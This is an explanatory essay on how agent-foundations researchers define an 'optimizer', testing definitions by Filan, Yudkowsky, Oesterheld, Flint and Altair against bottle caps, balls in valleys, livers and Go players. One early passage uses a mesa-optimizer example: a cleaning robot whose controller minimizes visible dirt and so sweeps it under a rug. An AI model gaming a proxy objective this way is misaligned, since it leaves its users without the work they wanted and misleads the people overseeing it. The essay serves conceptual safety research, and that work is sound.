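# Bottle caps, balls in valleys and other passive objects as tests of what counts as an optimizer

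## What the bottle cap and the ball in the valley are meant to test

An optimizer, loosely speaking, is something that pushes outcomes towards a goal, such as a chess player trying to win or a computer program searching for the shortest delivery route. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that tries to say what agents and goals are in mathematical and physical terms, want an exact definition of an optimizer but have not agreed on one. Much of their debate is about a few everyday objects that hardly anyone would call optimizers but that fit one proposed definition or another.

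A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle. Without it, the water would slowly evaporate, or spill as soon as somebody knocked the bottle over. So the cap makes a large difference to where the water ends up, by being rigid and the right shape.

A ball released on the side of a valley rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the lowest point. It ends up there even if it starts higher up or on the opposite slope, and it returns if pushed away. Gravity, friction and the shape of the ground explain all of this behavior, although it looks much like persistence.

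Three more objects belong with the bottle cap and the ball in the valley. A rock on a beach remains a rock because chemical bonds hold its molecules together. A dam across a river maintains a lake. A human liver keeps its owner alive, and so keeps money coming into the owner's bank account. The cap, the rock, the valley and the dam are passive structures, which affect an outcome through their shape, rigidity or position, without sensing or choosing anything. The liver is different because it is a complicated organ that responds to what is in the blood. It is included because nobody thinks a liver is working towards a bank balance, even though the balance depends on it.

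### Where the cap came from, and why anyone cared

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, published the bottle cap example in a 2018 blog post, "Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers". He credited Abram Demski, another researcher in the field, with coming up with it in conversation.

Filan was worried about a practical problem in reinforcement learning, where a training program adjusts a controller (here a neural network that takes in observations and puts out actions) until it earns a high reward. The people running the training know that it is optimization, but they may not know whether the resulting controller also optimizes, choosing each action because it scores well on some measure of the controller's own. Suppose the designers reward a cleaning robot for clean floors, but its controller scores actions by how little dirt the camera shows. The two measures agree during training. In a house with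 a large rug they may differ, because dirt swept under the rug is hidden from the camera, and the robot will then competently reduce visible dirt instead of cleaning the floors.

Such a controller was later called a "mesa-optimizer". Evan Hubinger, in conversation with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), used the term for a trained model that itself does optimization, and called the objective it actually pursues its "mesa-objective". The prefix is Greek and was chosen as the opposite of "meta".

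Filan wanted to be able to tell whether a system is an optimizer before running it. Ideally, he wrote, a person could check a definition of optimization against the system's source code. Gradient ascent, for example, repeatedly takes a small step in whichever direction raises some quantity, and a reader can see from the code alone that each step improves the quantity a little. A definition that required watching the system run would defeat much of the purpose, since one reason for having the definition is to avoid running systems that meet it.

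The bottle cap matters because any working machine is full of parts that resemble it, in that the machine works much better with them than without them. If a definition counts the cap as an optimizer, it will probably count most of those parts too, so someone who applies it to a controller will learn very little from a positive result.

### How an example counts against a definition

A definition of "optimizer" gives a condition that all optimizers, and only optimizers, should meet. One clear example of a false positive (a non-optimizer that meets the condition) or a false negative (an optimizer that doesn't) is enough to refute the definition as stated.

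Filan has given both a false positive and a false negative for the view that a system is optimizing for a goal if the goal is better met than it would be with the system missing or scrambled. The bottle cap is the false positive. For the false negative, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a type of thought experiment from the philosophy of moral responsibility. A competent Go player is thinking hard about how to win, imagining the results of various moves and choosing the promising ones. Unknown to the player, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind, ready to take over if the player starts blundering or dies, and he would play even better. Removing the player would therefore make that side more likely to win, so the definition implies that the player is not optimizing for victory, which is absurd.

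For Filan's practical purpose, false positives waste the time of whoever is inspecting the controller, and if there are enough of them, people stop paying attention to the result. A single false negative could lead somebody to deploy a controller in the mistaken belief that it is not steering towards anything.

Every argument of this kind depends on judging, independently of the definition, that the cap is plainly not an optimizer and the Go player plainly is. A defender of the definition can amend it, accept the odd verdict, or reject the question.

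Defenders of a definition usually respond to a counterexample by keeping their judgement about the case and amending the definition to fit it. The amendment can then give the wrong result in another case, as a comment on Filan's Frankfurt piece shows. If a definition allows any goal at all, everything counts as an optimizer, because anything can be described as trying to do exactly what it did. The commenter therefore proposes allowing only goals that are simple to state in some background language. But suppose Alice has spent her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when in fact it destroys them. Alice likes paintings, so she presses the button regularly. "Destroying paintings" is a simple goal that fits what she brings about, so a naive version of the amended definition assigns it to her. The commenter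 argues that to avoid this result, the definition has to account for what she could reasonably have believed, and it is hard to say whose standard of reasonableness should apply.

Another option is to accept a definition's verdict that these objects are optimizers and give up the judgement that they are not. Dovetail, a research group that counts the search for a formal definition among its core problems, does this for the ball but not for the cap. Its wiki page *Defining optimization* observes that most attempts at a definition will count anything that settles into a stable end state. The group says it tends to "bite this bullet" and call such systems optimizers, adding that agents are the more interesting class. It treats the bottle cap as a difficult case, and says it would not typically call the cap an optimizer, or a capped bottle sitting still an optimizing system. If the ball counts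 as an optimizer, the term no longer distinguishes the things people worry about. Distinguishing them then depends on the term "agent", which is at least as hard to define.

The third response is that the question has no answer. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint argues that asking whether the liver is the part of a person that does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He would rather "dissolve the concept of an optimizer" and ask about whole systems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is right, there is no fact about whether the cap is an optimizer, so a definition can't get it wrong. But Filan's problem remains, because someone about to switch on a trained controller still needs to know whether it will keep pushing the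 world in some direction when conditions change, whatever they call that.

The bottle cap is stronger evidence against a definition than the ball is. Hardly anyone in this literature is willing to call the cap an optimizer, so a definition that includes it has a real problem. Informed people disagree about the ball. Flint's definition counts the ball in its valley as a weak case of an optimizing system, and Dovetail broadly agrees, so including the ball is at most a debatable fault.

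### The ball, described exactly

The disagreement about the ball is hard to follow without some terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time. The ball illustrates each of these terms.

The configuration space is the set of all states that the chosen description allows the system to be in. For a ball that can only roll east or west, the states are all pairs $(x, v)$, where $x$ is its position in metres east of the lowest point and $v$ is its velocity. The person describing the system chooses the space, and that choice can leave out a weakness. Flint remarks that the ball would no longer roll to the bottom if it turned into a cube, but a space made only of positions and velocities has no state in which the ball is a cube.

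The target set is the small set of states towards which the system tends. Here it has one member, $(0, 0)$, where the ball is at rest at the bottom. In a valley with several dips, it would have one member for each dip. The standard mathematical term is "attractor", and Flint says his idea is very close to that of a dynamical system with attractors.

The basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system reaches the target set. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives the usual formal definition, in which the basin $B(A)$ of an attractor $A$ is the set of all starting states $x_0$ for which $x(t, x_0)$, the system's state at time $t$, converges to $A$ as $t$ goes to infinity. If the valley's rim lies 10 metres west of the bottom and 40 metres east of it, a ball released from rest anywhere between the two rims will end up at the bottom, so all those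 states are in the basin. A ball released just beyond the western rim rolls into the next valley. The starting state includes velocity as well as position, so a ball that is 5 metres from the bottom but moving fast enough to clear the rim starts outside the basin.

Without friction, the ball would roll back and forth forever, and it would stay at rest at the bottom only if it started there at rest. The basin would be no larger than the target. With friction, the ball's energy goes into the ground and the air as heat. Daniel C's December 2025 post, *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, explains why something like this must happen whenever many starting states lead to few end states. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of everything can never merge into one. A part of the world can lose variety only if the differences go somewhere else.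 The ball's motion looks like a funnel because describing it by $x$ and $v$ leaves out the slightly warmed grass.

A perturbation is an outside change to the system's state while it is running, such as a kick to the ball. The kick puts the ball in a new state, and what happens next depends on whether that state lies in the basin. If the resting ball is moved 6 metres west, it comes back, but if it is moved 12 metres west, it does not.

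This suggests a way to measure how much disturbance a system can withstand. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* defines a "minimal critical shock" as the smallest distance from the attractor to a state outside the basin, counting only states that have some chance of occurring. If the only possible disturbance is to pick the ball up and set it down elsewhere, the minimal critical shock for this valley is 10 metres, the distance to the nearer rim. The gentle 40-metre slope on the other side does not raise it. If the ball can also be kicked, its state includes both position and speed, so someone has to decide how many metres of displacement should count as equal to a given speed. The paper suggests a weighted distance for such cases.

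### The proposed definitions

The definitions that these cases test fall into five families.

- Comparison definitions: a part optimizes for a goal if the goal is much better met than it would be were the part absent or random.
- Convergence definitions: a system optimizes if it moves from a basin of attraction into a smaller target set and returns there after a perturbation. Flint's is the best-known.
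- Convergence with extra conditions: the system must converge and must also have some further property, which the proposer picks in order to exclude marbles in bowls and damped pendulums.
- Internal-search definitions: a system optimizes only if it searches among options and scores them by an objective represented inside it. Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, quotes the standard statement, from the paper "Risks from Learned Optimization", which uses the bottle cap as its example of something that runs no such search.
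- Goal-prediction definitions: a system is an agent or optimizer if assuming a goal predicts or compresses its behaviour well.

People new to the subject still learn about it through these objects. *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a recent question on the forum LessWrong from a reader of posts about controlling AI systems, asks whether there is an accepted threshold between the two. The respondent calls this "kind of an open research question" and refers the questioner to Filan's post on bottle caps and to Flint's post. The respondent also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a thing is more like an optimizer the more reliably it converges on a target, whatever state it starts in and whatever obstacles stand in its way. By that rule, the ball is somewhat like an optimizer because it reaches the valley floor from many starting points, but the case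 is much weaker because a plank laid across the slope would stop it.

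## Definitions that ask what would happen without the part

Under comparison definitions, whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on what would happen without it, so nobody has to look inside the system. Filan's 2018 version makes this a matter of degree, based on how much better the goal is met than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random.

Filan said that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld had both proposed definitions of this type. Yudkowsky's is in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), and Oesterheld's is in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015). Both differ slightly from Filan's version, and the differences affect how strong a counterexample the bottle cap is.

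### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky wanted a number for how strongly a mind, or any other process, steers the world. His method needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best. It also needs a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if no optimization were going on. The score of an outcome $x$ is then

$$\text{bits}(x) = -\log_2 P_0(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x),$$

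where $P_0$ is the baseline probability. Each extra bit means that the result was half as likely to come about by chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who gets the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the score is $-\log_2(2/8) = 2$ bits. A result that would take a million random tries to match scores 19.9 bits, according to LessWrong's reference page *Optimization*.

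The formula uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second-best outcome gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The formula also leaves out how much work went into the result. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, although both are equally easy to press. This omission matters for the bottle cap, which gets its result by staying where it is.

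Yudkowsky's baseline is a world without optimization, whereas Filan's is the actual world with one part missing or scrambled. In a world without optimization, there would be no bottle and nobody would have filled it. Water sitting in a clean glass vessel would be extremely improbable there, so the outcome would get a very high score, but we could not tell from the score whether to credit the cap, the glass or the person at the tap. To learn about the cap in particular, we have to change only the cap and keep everything else as it is. Doing this turns a measure of how improbable an outcome is into a test of whether a given part is an optimizer.

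### The same cap with different baselines

Suppose a bottle of water stands on a desk in a busy office for a year, and the goal is for the water to still be in it at the end. With the cap on, the water is certain to stay. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| What is there instead of the cap | Chance that the water is still in the bottle | The cap's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/1024 | 10 bits |
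| A loose lump of plastic resting on the neck | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Another lid from the same batch | almost 1 | about 0 bits |

The cap and the water are the same in every row, but the cap is a strong optimizer when the baseline is no cap and not an optimizer when the baseline is another lid. Filan's wording allows both absence and "something random" as baselines, and these differ by 8 bits here. "Something random" is also vague, since it could mean scrambling the cap's molecules, which would probably leave a little dust on the water, or putting the cap back at a random angle, which might leave it upside down on the neck.

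The score also depends on less obvious choices, such as the time period and what the owner would do without the cap. Over an hour instead of a year, an open bottle might keep its water with probability 9/10, which would give the cap only 0.15 bits. Over the year, the cap's score drops to about 1 bit if the owner, finding it missing, would have sealed the bottle with cling film half the time.

One could argue that absence is the proper baseline because people can test it. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defends this baseline with the example of a room-tidying robot. If the commenter thinks the room would have only a 1/2048 probability of being tidy without the robot, then a robot that gets it tidy scores 11 bits. Another commenter objects that such probabilities exist only in somebody's head. A person who knew everything would already know that the robot was going to tidy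 the room, so the result would not be improbable, and nothing would ever count as an optimizer. The first commenter answers that the comparison is with a fixed alternative, and that anyone who dislikes talk of imaginary worlds can run a controlled experiment by setting up the messy room with the robot, recording what happens, and then setting it up the same way without the robot.

I think this answer works against the worry about knowledge, but it does not help with the bottle cap. The same experiment with bottles gives the cap 10 bits. The robot scores only one bit more, and the cap would score higher than the robot in a slightly busier office, where open bottles get knocked over more often. The experiment measures how unlikely the goal would have been without the part, and a piece of plastic can score as high on that measure as a machine with sensors.

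Others doubt that absence is always so easy to define. One commenter says that finding the right default probabilities is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and picking up a nearby water bottle is easier than assembling one from its scattered molecules, but the formula ranks these correctly only if somebody has already put those facts into the baseline. Alex Altair accepts this dependence on the baseline in his draft *Introduction to optimization* (2023). He imagines a rocket that carries samples back to Earth from another planet. An observer could compare its arrival with the samples being anywhere in the space around the two planets, or only with outcomes that release the same amount of energy from the fuel. The arrival is less surprising when the observer takes more as given.

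The measure is meaningful even though it depends on a baseline, just as speed is meaningful even though it depends on a frame of reference. But we can use it to decide whether the cap is an optimizer only after someone has picked a baseline and a threshold. If people pick the baseline that gives the answer they already had in mind, the definition hasn't helped them decide.

For the ball in the valley, the part to remove is the valley, because removing the ball leaves nothing to be at the bottom. Altair has a version of this case in which space probes land on a planet hidden by fog and, surprisingly, keep rolling towards one another because the planet is covered in craters. Suppose the floor takes up 1/64 of a crater's area (again an invented figure). Someone who expected the probes to stay where they landed would assign 6 bits to a probe that ends up on the floor, while someone with a map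 of the craters would expect it there and assign it roughly none.

### Oesterheld's way of choosing the alternatives

Oesterheld was working on preference utilitarianism, the view that we should act to satisfy preferences as far as possible. He wanted to state it exactly for a cellular automaton, a toy universe of cells that change state by fixed rules. Nothing in such a universe is labelled as an agent, so he needed a way to tell which preferences, if any, to ascribe to a given structure, his term for a pattern of cells.

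He starts from what we might do with a very odd organism, which is to put it into different environments and see what it does to them. If some quantity goes up each time, perhaps the organism wants it to. But this can't be the whole test, because entropy also goes up almost everywhere, "with or without the structure", and we do not usually say that things want more entropy. To deal with such cases, he treats a goal $u$ as a hypothesis that explains the structure $s$, and applies Bayes' theorem:

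$$P(u \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}.$$

Here $P(s \mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize $u$ would pick $s$, out of all the structures that could fill the same space. These probabilities must add up to 1, so if a great many structures serve the goal equally well, each gets only a small share, and finding one of them is weak evidence for the goal. $P(u)$ is lower for goals that take longer to describe, which counts against goals contrived to fit whatever the structure does.

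We can apply this to the cap, again with invented numbers. Say there are 1,000 ways of arranging that amount of plastic on the neck of the bottle, and 10 of them keep the water in. A chooser who wants the water to stay picks each of those 10 with probability 1/10. A chooser who doesn't care picks each of the 1,000 with probability 1/1,000. Finding one of the 10 therefore multiplies the odds that the chooser wants the water to stay, rather than doesn't care, by 100. If we started with odds of 20 to 1 against the water goal, we would end with odds of 5 to 1 in favour of it.

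Oesterheld's method compares the cap with a weighted set of everything that could have been in its place, so we don't have to choose between absence, a lump and another lid. This is more principled, but it still assigns the cap a goal. That is less strange than it looks, because Oesterheld deliberately treats "$u$ is the goal of this structure" and "maximizing $u$ was the goal of whoever chose this structure" as the same hypothesis, and somebody did choose the cap to keep water in. This works for a theory of what purposes things serve, but it doesn't separate the chosen object from whoever chose it, as Filan's question requires. Oesterheld also warns that "trivial agents with trivial preferences" might dominate his sums, and he presents the formalization as something that further work may revise or discard.

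### Escaping by simplicity, and the liver

Yudkowsky says that a high score justifies calling something an optimizer only if the label also makes for a shorter description. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is takes up space in a message, and the account of what happens next must become shorter by at least that much. There must also be no better description that avoids talk of optimization altogether. His example is a coin that always comes up heads. Thirty heads in a row would score 30 bits against the baseline of a fair coin, but "the coin always comes up heads" predicts the same thing without saying that the coin *wants* to come up heads.

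A commenter on his post adds that if we knew any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence that no optimizer was involved, even though the chance of doing so well without one is only 1/1024. The score's value as evidence depends on how well each explanation predicts the result. For the bottle cap, "a rigid lid that fits the neck" and "something that wants the water to stay" predict equally well that the water will stay, and the first also predicts that a cracked cap will leak.

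The cap therefore gets a high score but fails Yudkowsky's other conditions. Filan admitted that this made the cap a not especially compelling counterexample, but he was uneasy about ruling it out this way, because some systems optimize badly, in complicated ways, and yet are easy to predict from their source code. For example, a route-planning program might compare thousands of delivery routes but tend to get stuck on mediocre ones. Assuming that it finds the shortest route would predict its output poorly, while running the code would predict it perfectly. Under the simplicity condition, we should then describe the program mechanically and not as an optimizer, even though all it does is search for short routes.

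Yudkowsky acknowledges that his condition depends on who is describing the system. He calls it an epistemic criterion, and says that a sufficiently powerful mind might model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without mentioning what the human wants. This may be acceptable for his purpose, which is to ask when it is useful to describe something as an optimizer, but it is awkward for someone inspecting a trained controller. Better tools for predicting the controller mechanically would give the inspector less reason to call it an optimizer, even though the controller had not changed.

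Two commenters on his post find the same difficulty in checkers. One points out that a program can now play provably correct checkers from the standard starting position. The commenter suggests that, by this reasoning, playing checkers takes no optimization power, because a computer can do it as deterministically as water runs downhill. The other replies that a known solution may still have taken optimization to produce. I agree with the second, because otherwise a problem would stop being an optimization problem once somebody solved it.

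Filan wanted a counterexample that could not be dismissed so easily for being simple, so he considered whether his liver, which is hard to describe, optimizes his bank balance. If the chance of his salary still arriving throughout the next year were one in a million without a liver (an invented figure), the liver would score about 20 bits, twice as many as the cap. It also does well when compared with a liver that behaves differently, instead of with no liver. Filan says it is hard to imagine anything his liver could do that would make him much richer, as long as the rest of his body works as it does. The liver therefore seems to be doing nearly the best possible job of maximizing his bank balance, which is plainly the wrong way to describe it. He finds it more correct, though less precise, to say that the liver breaks down certain substances, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion.

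I am not sure that the liver is as strong a counterexample to Yudkowsky's definition as Filan suggests. "It maximizes the bank balance" is short, but it predicts very little of what a liver does, such as making bile. It also wrongly implies that the liver would behave differently if an employer stopped paying. Adding it to a full description of the liver would not make the whole description any shorter. The liver does refute the bare comparison definition, which doesn't require the goal to explain anything.

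The bare definition varies the part and holds its surroundings fixed. Oesterheld's odd organism suggests the opposite experiment. If the same liver were put into someone without a job, it would do its usual work without bringing in a salary. If we require the goal to do better in many environments, the bank balance looks like an accident of where the liver happens to be. The cap meets this requirement fairly well, however, since it would also keep water in a bottle lying on its side, rolling around in a car or standing in the sun. Varying the surroundings therefore handles the liver better than the cap, while the reverse is true of a simple mechanical description.

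It doesn't help to say that the liver optimizes for health and that money is only a consequence of health, because health is itself a consequence of clean blood and digested food. The same reasoning would push the goal back to those, and eventually to the liver's exact physical effects, but everything optimizes for its own effects in that sense. Another repair is to say that the cap and the liver are merely downstream from an optimizer. Flint, as before, would refuse to look for the optimizer inside the person at all.

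A bank balance also passes the comparison test. One commenter asks Yudkowsky how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. If Filan's savings pay for medicine that his liver needs, then removing the savings damages the liver. Under the bare comparison definition, the liver and the bank balance optimize for each other.

### Comparing with what the system does by default

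In *The optimization toolbox* (2023), another draft, Altair proposes using the system's usual behaviour as the baseline instead, because some systems drift towards better or worse states by default. He thinks comparing what happened with this baseline lets us talk about things like bottle caps as optimizers "much more precisely".

His measure begins with how far a system moves up the ranking. If a system starts in state $x$ and is in state $x_t$ some time later, its relative optimization is $R(x) = \text{bits}(x_t) - \text{bits}(x)$. He then takes the average of $R$ over a set $X$ of possible starting states. The counterfactual optimization is the difference between the actual movement and this average:

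$$C(x) = R(x) - \text{average of } R \text{ over } X.$$

Suppose a full bottle scores 10 bits and an empty one scores 0. A capped bottle starts full and stays full, so $R$ is zero. This helps explain why the cap is confusing, because it does not move the water up the ranking. An open bottle goes from full to empty, so its $R$ is −10. If $X$ contains only open bottles, the capped one gets $0 - (-10) = 10$ bits. If half the bottles in $X$ have caps, the average $R$ is −5 and the score falls to 5, and if they all have caps, the score is 0. The score therefore still depends on a baseline, but we now choose a set of starting states instead of a replacement for the cap. Altair suggests using all possible starting states or a statistical sample of them, but a sample of bottles from a shop and a sample from a recycling bin would give very different answers.

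If we divide the side of the valley into eight equally likely starting bands and rank lower bands as better, a ball in the bottom band has 3 bits and one in the top band has none. A ball that rolls all the way down therefore gains 3 bits. But balls in this valley always end up at the bottom, and their average gain over the eight bands is about 1.9 bits. A ball from the top band beats that average by 1.1 bits only because it had further to roll, while one that starts at the bottom falls 1.9 bits short. These differences cancel out over all the starting points, so on average the ball gets no credit for rolling down, which is what the system does by default.

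This is the opposite of Dovetail's position, which includes the ball and leaves out the cap. Altair himself says, in a comment on his introduction, that his sense of optimization includes balls rolling into basins. He defines optimization as a system's state moving up a ranking over time, and the counterfactual measure supplements that definition. Anyone who used the measure as the definition would have to accept that the cap can be a better optimizer than the ball.

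The only commenter on the toolbox draft thinks it puts bottle caps in the wrong place. The commenter argues that a cap is not an optimizer because it stops keeping the water in when its environment changes. This objection is about robustness, not what would have happened by default. I find it more convincing than the calculation, because knowing that the cap beats an open bottle by 10 bits doesn't tell us whether the water would stay in if someone squeezed the bottle or loosened the cap.

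Altair also suggests a way to locate an optimizer within a system. His example is a grid in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, that reliably ends up in a highly ranked state. If changing a few cells and running the grid again makes the result worse, it is reasonable to say that the optimizer is located in those cells. He notes an exception. Altering some empty cells could create a moving pattern that destroys everything, like an asteroid, but nobody should say that those empty cells were part of the optimizer. Applied to the bottle, this method would pick out the cap, the base and the walls, since a hole in any of them lets the water out. It finds the parts that the result depends on, which may include parts that do no steering.

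He gives the biosphere as a case where the method finds no single location for the optimizer. If you destroyed any one square mile of the Earth's surface, life would eventually refill it, so he concludes that evolution is an optimizer spread over the whole planet. A comparison definition applied to each square mile separately would find that almost none made a lasting difference. When parts can replace one another, removing them one at a time can miss what they are all doing.

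### The Go player with a master behind him

Filan's Go player, with Shin Jinseo ready to take over, is replaceable in the same way. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts philosophical counterexamples to the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In the standard example, Alice decides to kill Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to kill him if she had decided not to. She could not have avoided killing him, but she still seems responsible, because the chip never did anything. Shin never does anything either, and the player works out every move himself.

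The comparison definition gets this case wrong. Suppose the player has a 60% chance of winning and Shin would have a 99% chance (my figures, not Filan's). *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by its expected number of bits. With Shin's play as the baseline, a win is worth $-\log_2 0.99$, or about 0.014 bits, and the player wins 60% of the time, so his expected score is about 0.009 bits. If losing is ranked above winning instead, a loss is worth 6.6 bits, because it had only a 1% chance under Shin. The player loses 40% of the time, so his expected score is about 2.7 bits. By this measure, he is optimizing about 300 times as hard for losing as for winning.

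One could try to save the definition by removing Shin as well, as Yudkowsky's original baseline would, since it contains no optimization processes. But then we would have to know that Shin is an optimizer before we could work out whether the player is one. We would also lose the simple procedure of removing one part and watching what happens, which is much of the appeal of Filan's version.

The same problem arises in ordinary situations. An airliner has two pilots, and if the one flying falls ill, the other lands the plane. Removing the first pilot therefore hardly changes the chance of arriving safely, even though he is certainly trying to get the plane there while he flies it. A definition that fails whenever there is a competent backup will fail often, because people provide backups for the jobs that matter most.

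A commenter on Filan's piece replies that we may have the wrong goal in mind. If the player wanted only for his side to win, then not letting Shin play is a failure to optimize for that goal. But he might be doing very well at another goal, such as having fun or winning alone, and Shin's help is useless for winning alone.

Writing the part into its own goal works for a Go player who cares about winning the game himself, but it causes trouble as a general repair because it makes any part indispensable by definition. The player can't win if he is absent, so the baseline probability of his winning is zero, and a win gets an infinite score. Similarly, if a bottle cap's goal is "this cap keeps the water in", that can't happen without the cap, so the cap counts as an infinitely strong optimizer.

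The reply is also wrong about some players. Suppose a player wants his team to win, has no interest in personal glory, and would gladly give up his seat if he knew who was standing behind him. He is choosing each move to help his team win, and hasn't switched to some other goal just because he doesn't know a better option is available. As with the woman at the painting button, the commenter's remedy is to judge the situation by the agent's own beliefs. Most people playing Go do not have Shin Jinseo waiting to replace them, so the player believes that his team would forfeit without him and that his moves improve its chances.

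I think that is the right diagnosis of the Go case, but it changes the definition a great deal. The definition now depends on what the part believes rather than on what would actually happen without it, and finding out what the part believes is impossible for a cap and difficult for an unfamiliar machine. We could use typical circumstances instead of beliefs. The player would then count as trying to win, because a typical player has no master in reserve. But a typical bottle has no spare cap in reserve either, so the cap would again score 10 bits.

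## Definitions by convergence to a target

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan suggests that Flint's definition correctly counts his Go player as optimizing to win, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent. Flint's definition depends on where a whole system tends to end up, and whether it still ends up there after a disturbance. Against a weaker opponent, the game tends towards a win from many different positions, and one careless move doesn't change that. Shin Jinseo's presence only makes the win more certain. Filan needs the qualification because the game tends towards a loss against a stronger opponent, however hard the player is thinking.

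His verdict goes a little beyond the definition, though. Flint's definition applies to the board, both players and Shin together. If the player fell asleep and Shin took over, the room would tend towards the same win. So the room is an optimizing system under the definition, but it doesn't follow that the player is the one doing the optimizing.

### The definition, clause by clause

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a target set from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. Researchers still use the idea, and LessWrong posts cited the essay as recently as May 2026.

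"System" means a complete physical system, containing both the thing that changes and whatever changes it. Flint's opening example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It stores a guess $x$, computes the slope of $(x^2-2)^2$ at that guess, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, the next steps start correcting it. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint insists that the configuration space be the physical states of the computer rather than the possible guesses. Otherwise, he says, we might study an inert part that something outside it is optimizing.

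The system must start within its basin, which need not be the whole configuration space. Flint's program does not reach $\sqrt2$ from every number the computer can represent, although he lists them all as starting points. A guess of −1 leads to $-\sqrt2$, an equally good minimum. A guess of 100 jumps to about −3,900 after one step and keeps getting further away. All guesses between 0.001 and 15 reach $\sqrt2$, which is enough to satisfy the definition.

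The phrase "tends to evolve towards" is ambiguous. A commenter points out that either the system must reach the target set, or somebody must supply a measure of distance by which it gets closer. If somebody supplies a ranking of all the states, the commenter adds, there may be little reason to divide them into targets and non-targets.

The basin must also be larger than the target set. Flint sometimes asks for a small target set and sometimes only for one smaller than the basin. Another commenter passed on remarks from a colleague at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, who noticed this difference and complained that Flint gives no rule for how large either set should be.

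One reviewer of the essay calls the last clause, about perturbations, redundant, because the earlier clauses already cover any push that leaves the system inside its basin. The reviewer is right when the perturbation changes only things the configuration space describes. But the clause adds to the definition when a perturbation changes something the description treats as fixed, such as the slope of the valley or the code of the program.

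### Ten bits for the ball

Flint counts the ball in a valley as an optimizing system, and a simple model shows how much it converges. Suppose the valley is full of thick oil, so that the ball cannot overshoot and its speed is proportional to its distance $x$ from the bottom. Then

$$x'(t) = -\frac{x(t)}{\tau}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x(t) = x(0)\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the ball moves. If it is 1 second, the ball covers about 63% of the remaining distance every second. A ball that starts 1 metre away comes within 1 millimetre after $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ seconds, and one that starts closer gets there sooner. In 6.9 seconds, a 2-metre range of starting points therefore shrinks to 2 millimetres, which is a thousandfold contraction, or $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits.

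An earlier post, *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation*, measures convergence this way. It defines the "work" done by an optimization process as the difference in entropy between the set of states where it starts and the set where it finishes. Each set contains every state at least as good as the one the process is in at that point. For a ball that starts exactly 1 metre from the bottom, the first set is every position within 1 metre of the bottom and the last is every position within 1 millimetre. If all positions in a set are equally likely, the entropy falls by the same 10 bits.

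The model also covers perturbations. If someone pushes the resting ball 0.5 metres up the slope, it returns to within a millimetre of its resting point after $\ln 500 \approx 6.2$ seconds. As we would expect from the reviewer's argument, the push only gives the same equation a new starting point.

The figure of 10 bits depends on treating a millimetre as close enough. After another 6.9 seconds, the ball would be within a micrometre and score 20 bits. After only the first second, its score would be 1.4 bits. The ball therefore has no single correct score, but the number is useful for comparing two systems over the same time and with the same precision.

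Flint calls the ball's optimization weak for a different reason, which is that it withstands few kinds of disturbance. The ball recovers from changes to its position and velocity, but not from changes to its shape or to the ground.

### Why the capped bottle fails

For the capped bottle, Flint takes the configuration space to be all arrangements of the water molecules, inside or outside the bottle. The basin and the target set are both the set of arrangements with all the water inside, since the water starts in the bottle and stays there. The contraction from basin to target set is therefore by a factor of 1, or $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

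He adds that the bottle does not recover from perturbations. If someone moves a single molecule outside, the cap does not bring it back. Flint recognizes that this is the same as his first reason, because if escaped molecules did return, the basin would include states with some water outside and would be larger than the target set.

The Johns Hopkins colleague objects that Flint gets this result by choosing the basin to match the target, and asks why the basin shouldn't include every arrangement of the water, inside and outside the bottle. This is a fair complaint about the presentation, but the verdict on an ordinary cap stays the same, because water outside the bottle doesn't tend to go in. That is a better reason for the verdict, since it depends on what the water does rather than on which starting states someone chose.

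A rock on a beach fails in the same way, since a chip that breaks off does not rejoin it.

Flint's other two negative cases are harder to defend. In one, several billiard balls are bouncing around a table. Moving one of them changes the arrangement in which they come to rest, so Flint concludes that they do not evolve towards a target set despite perturbations. But the arrangements in which every ball is still form such a set. The balls will stop whatever their initial speeds, even if someone moves or kicks one along the way. As Flint says, the table does not tend towards any particular arrangement, but the definition does not require one. He allows a tree to count although it could grow into any of a vast number of shapes.

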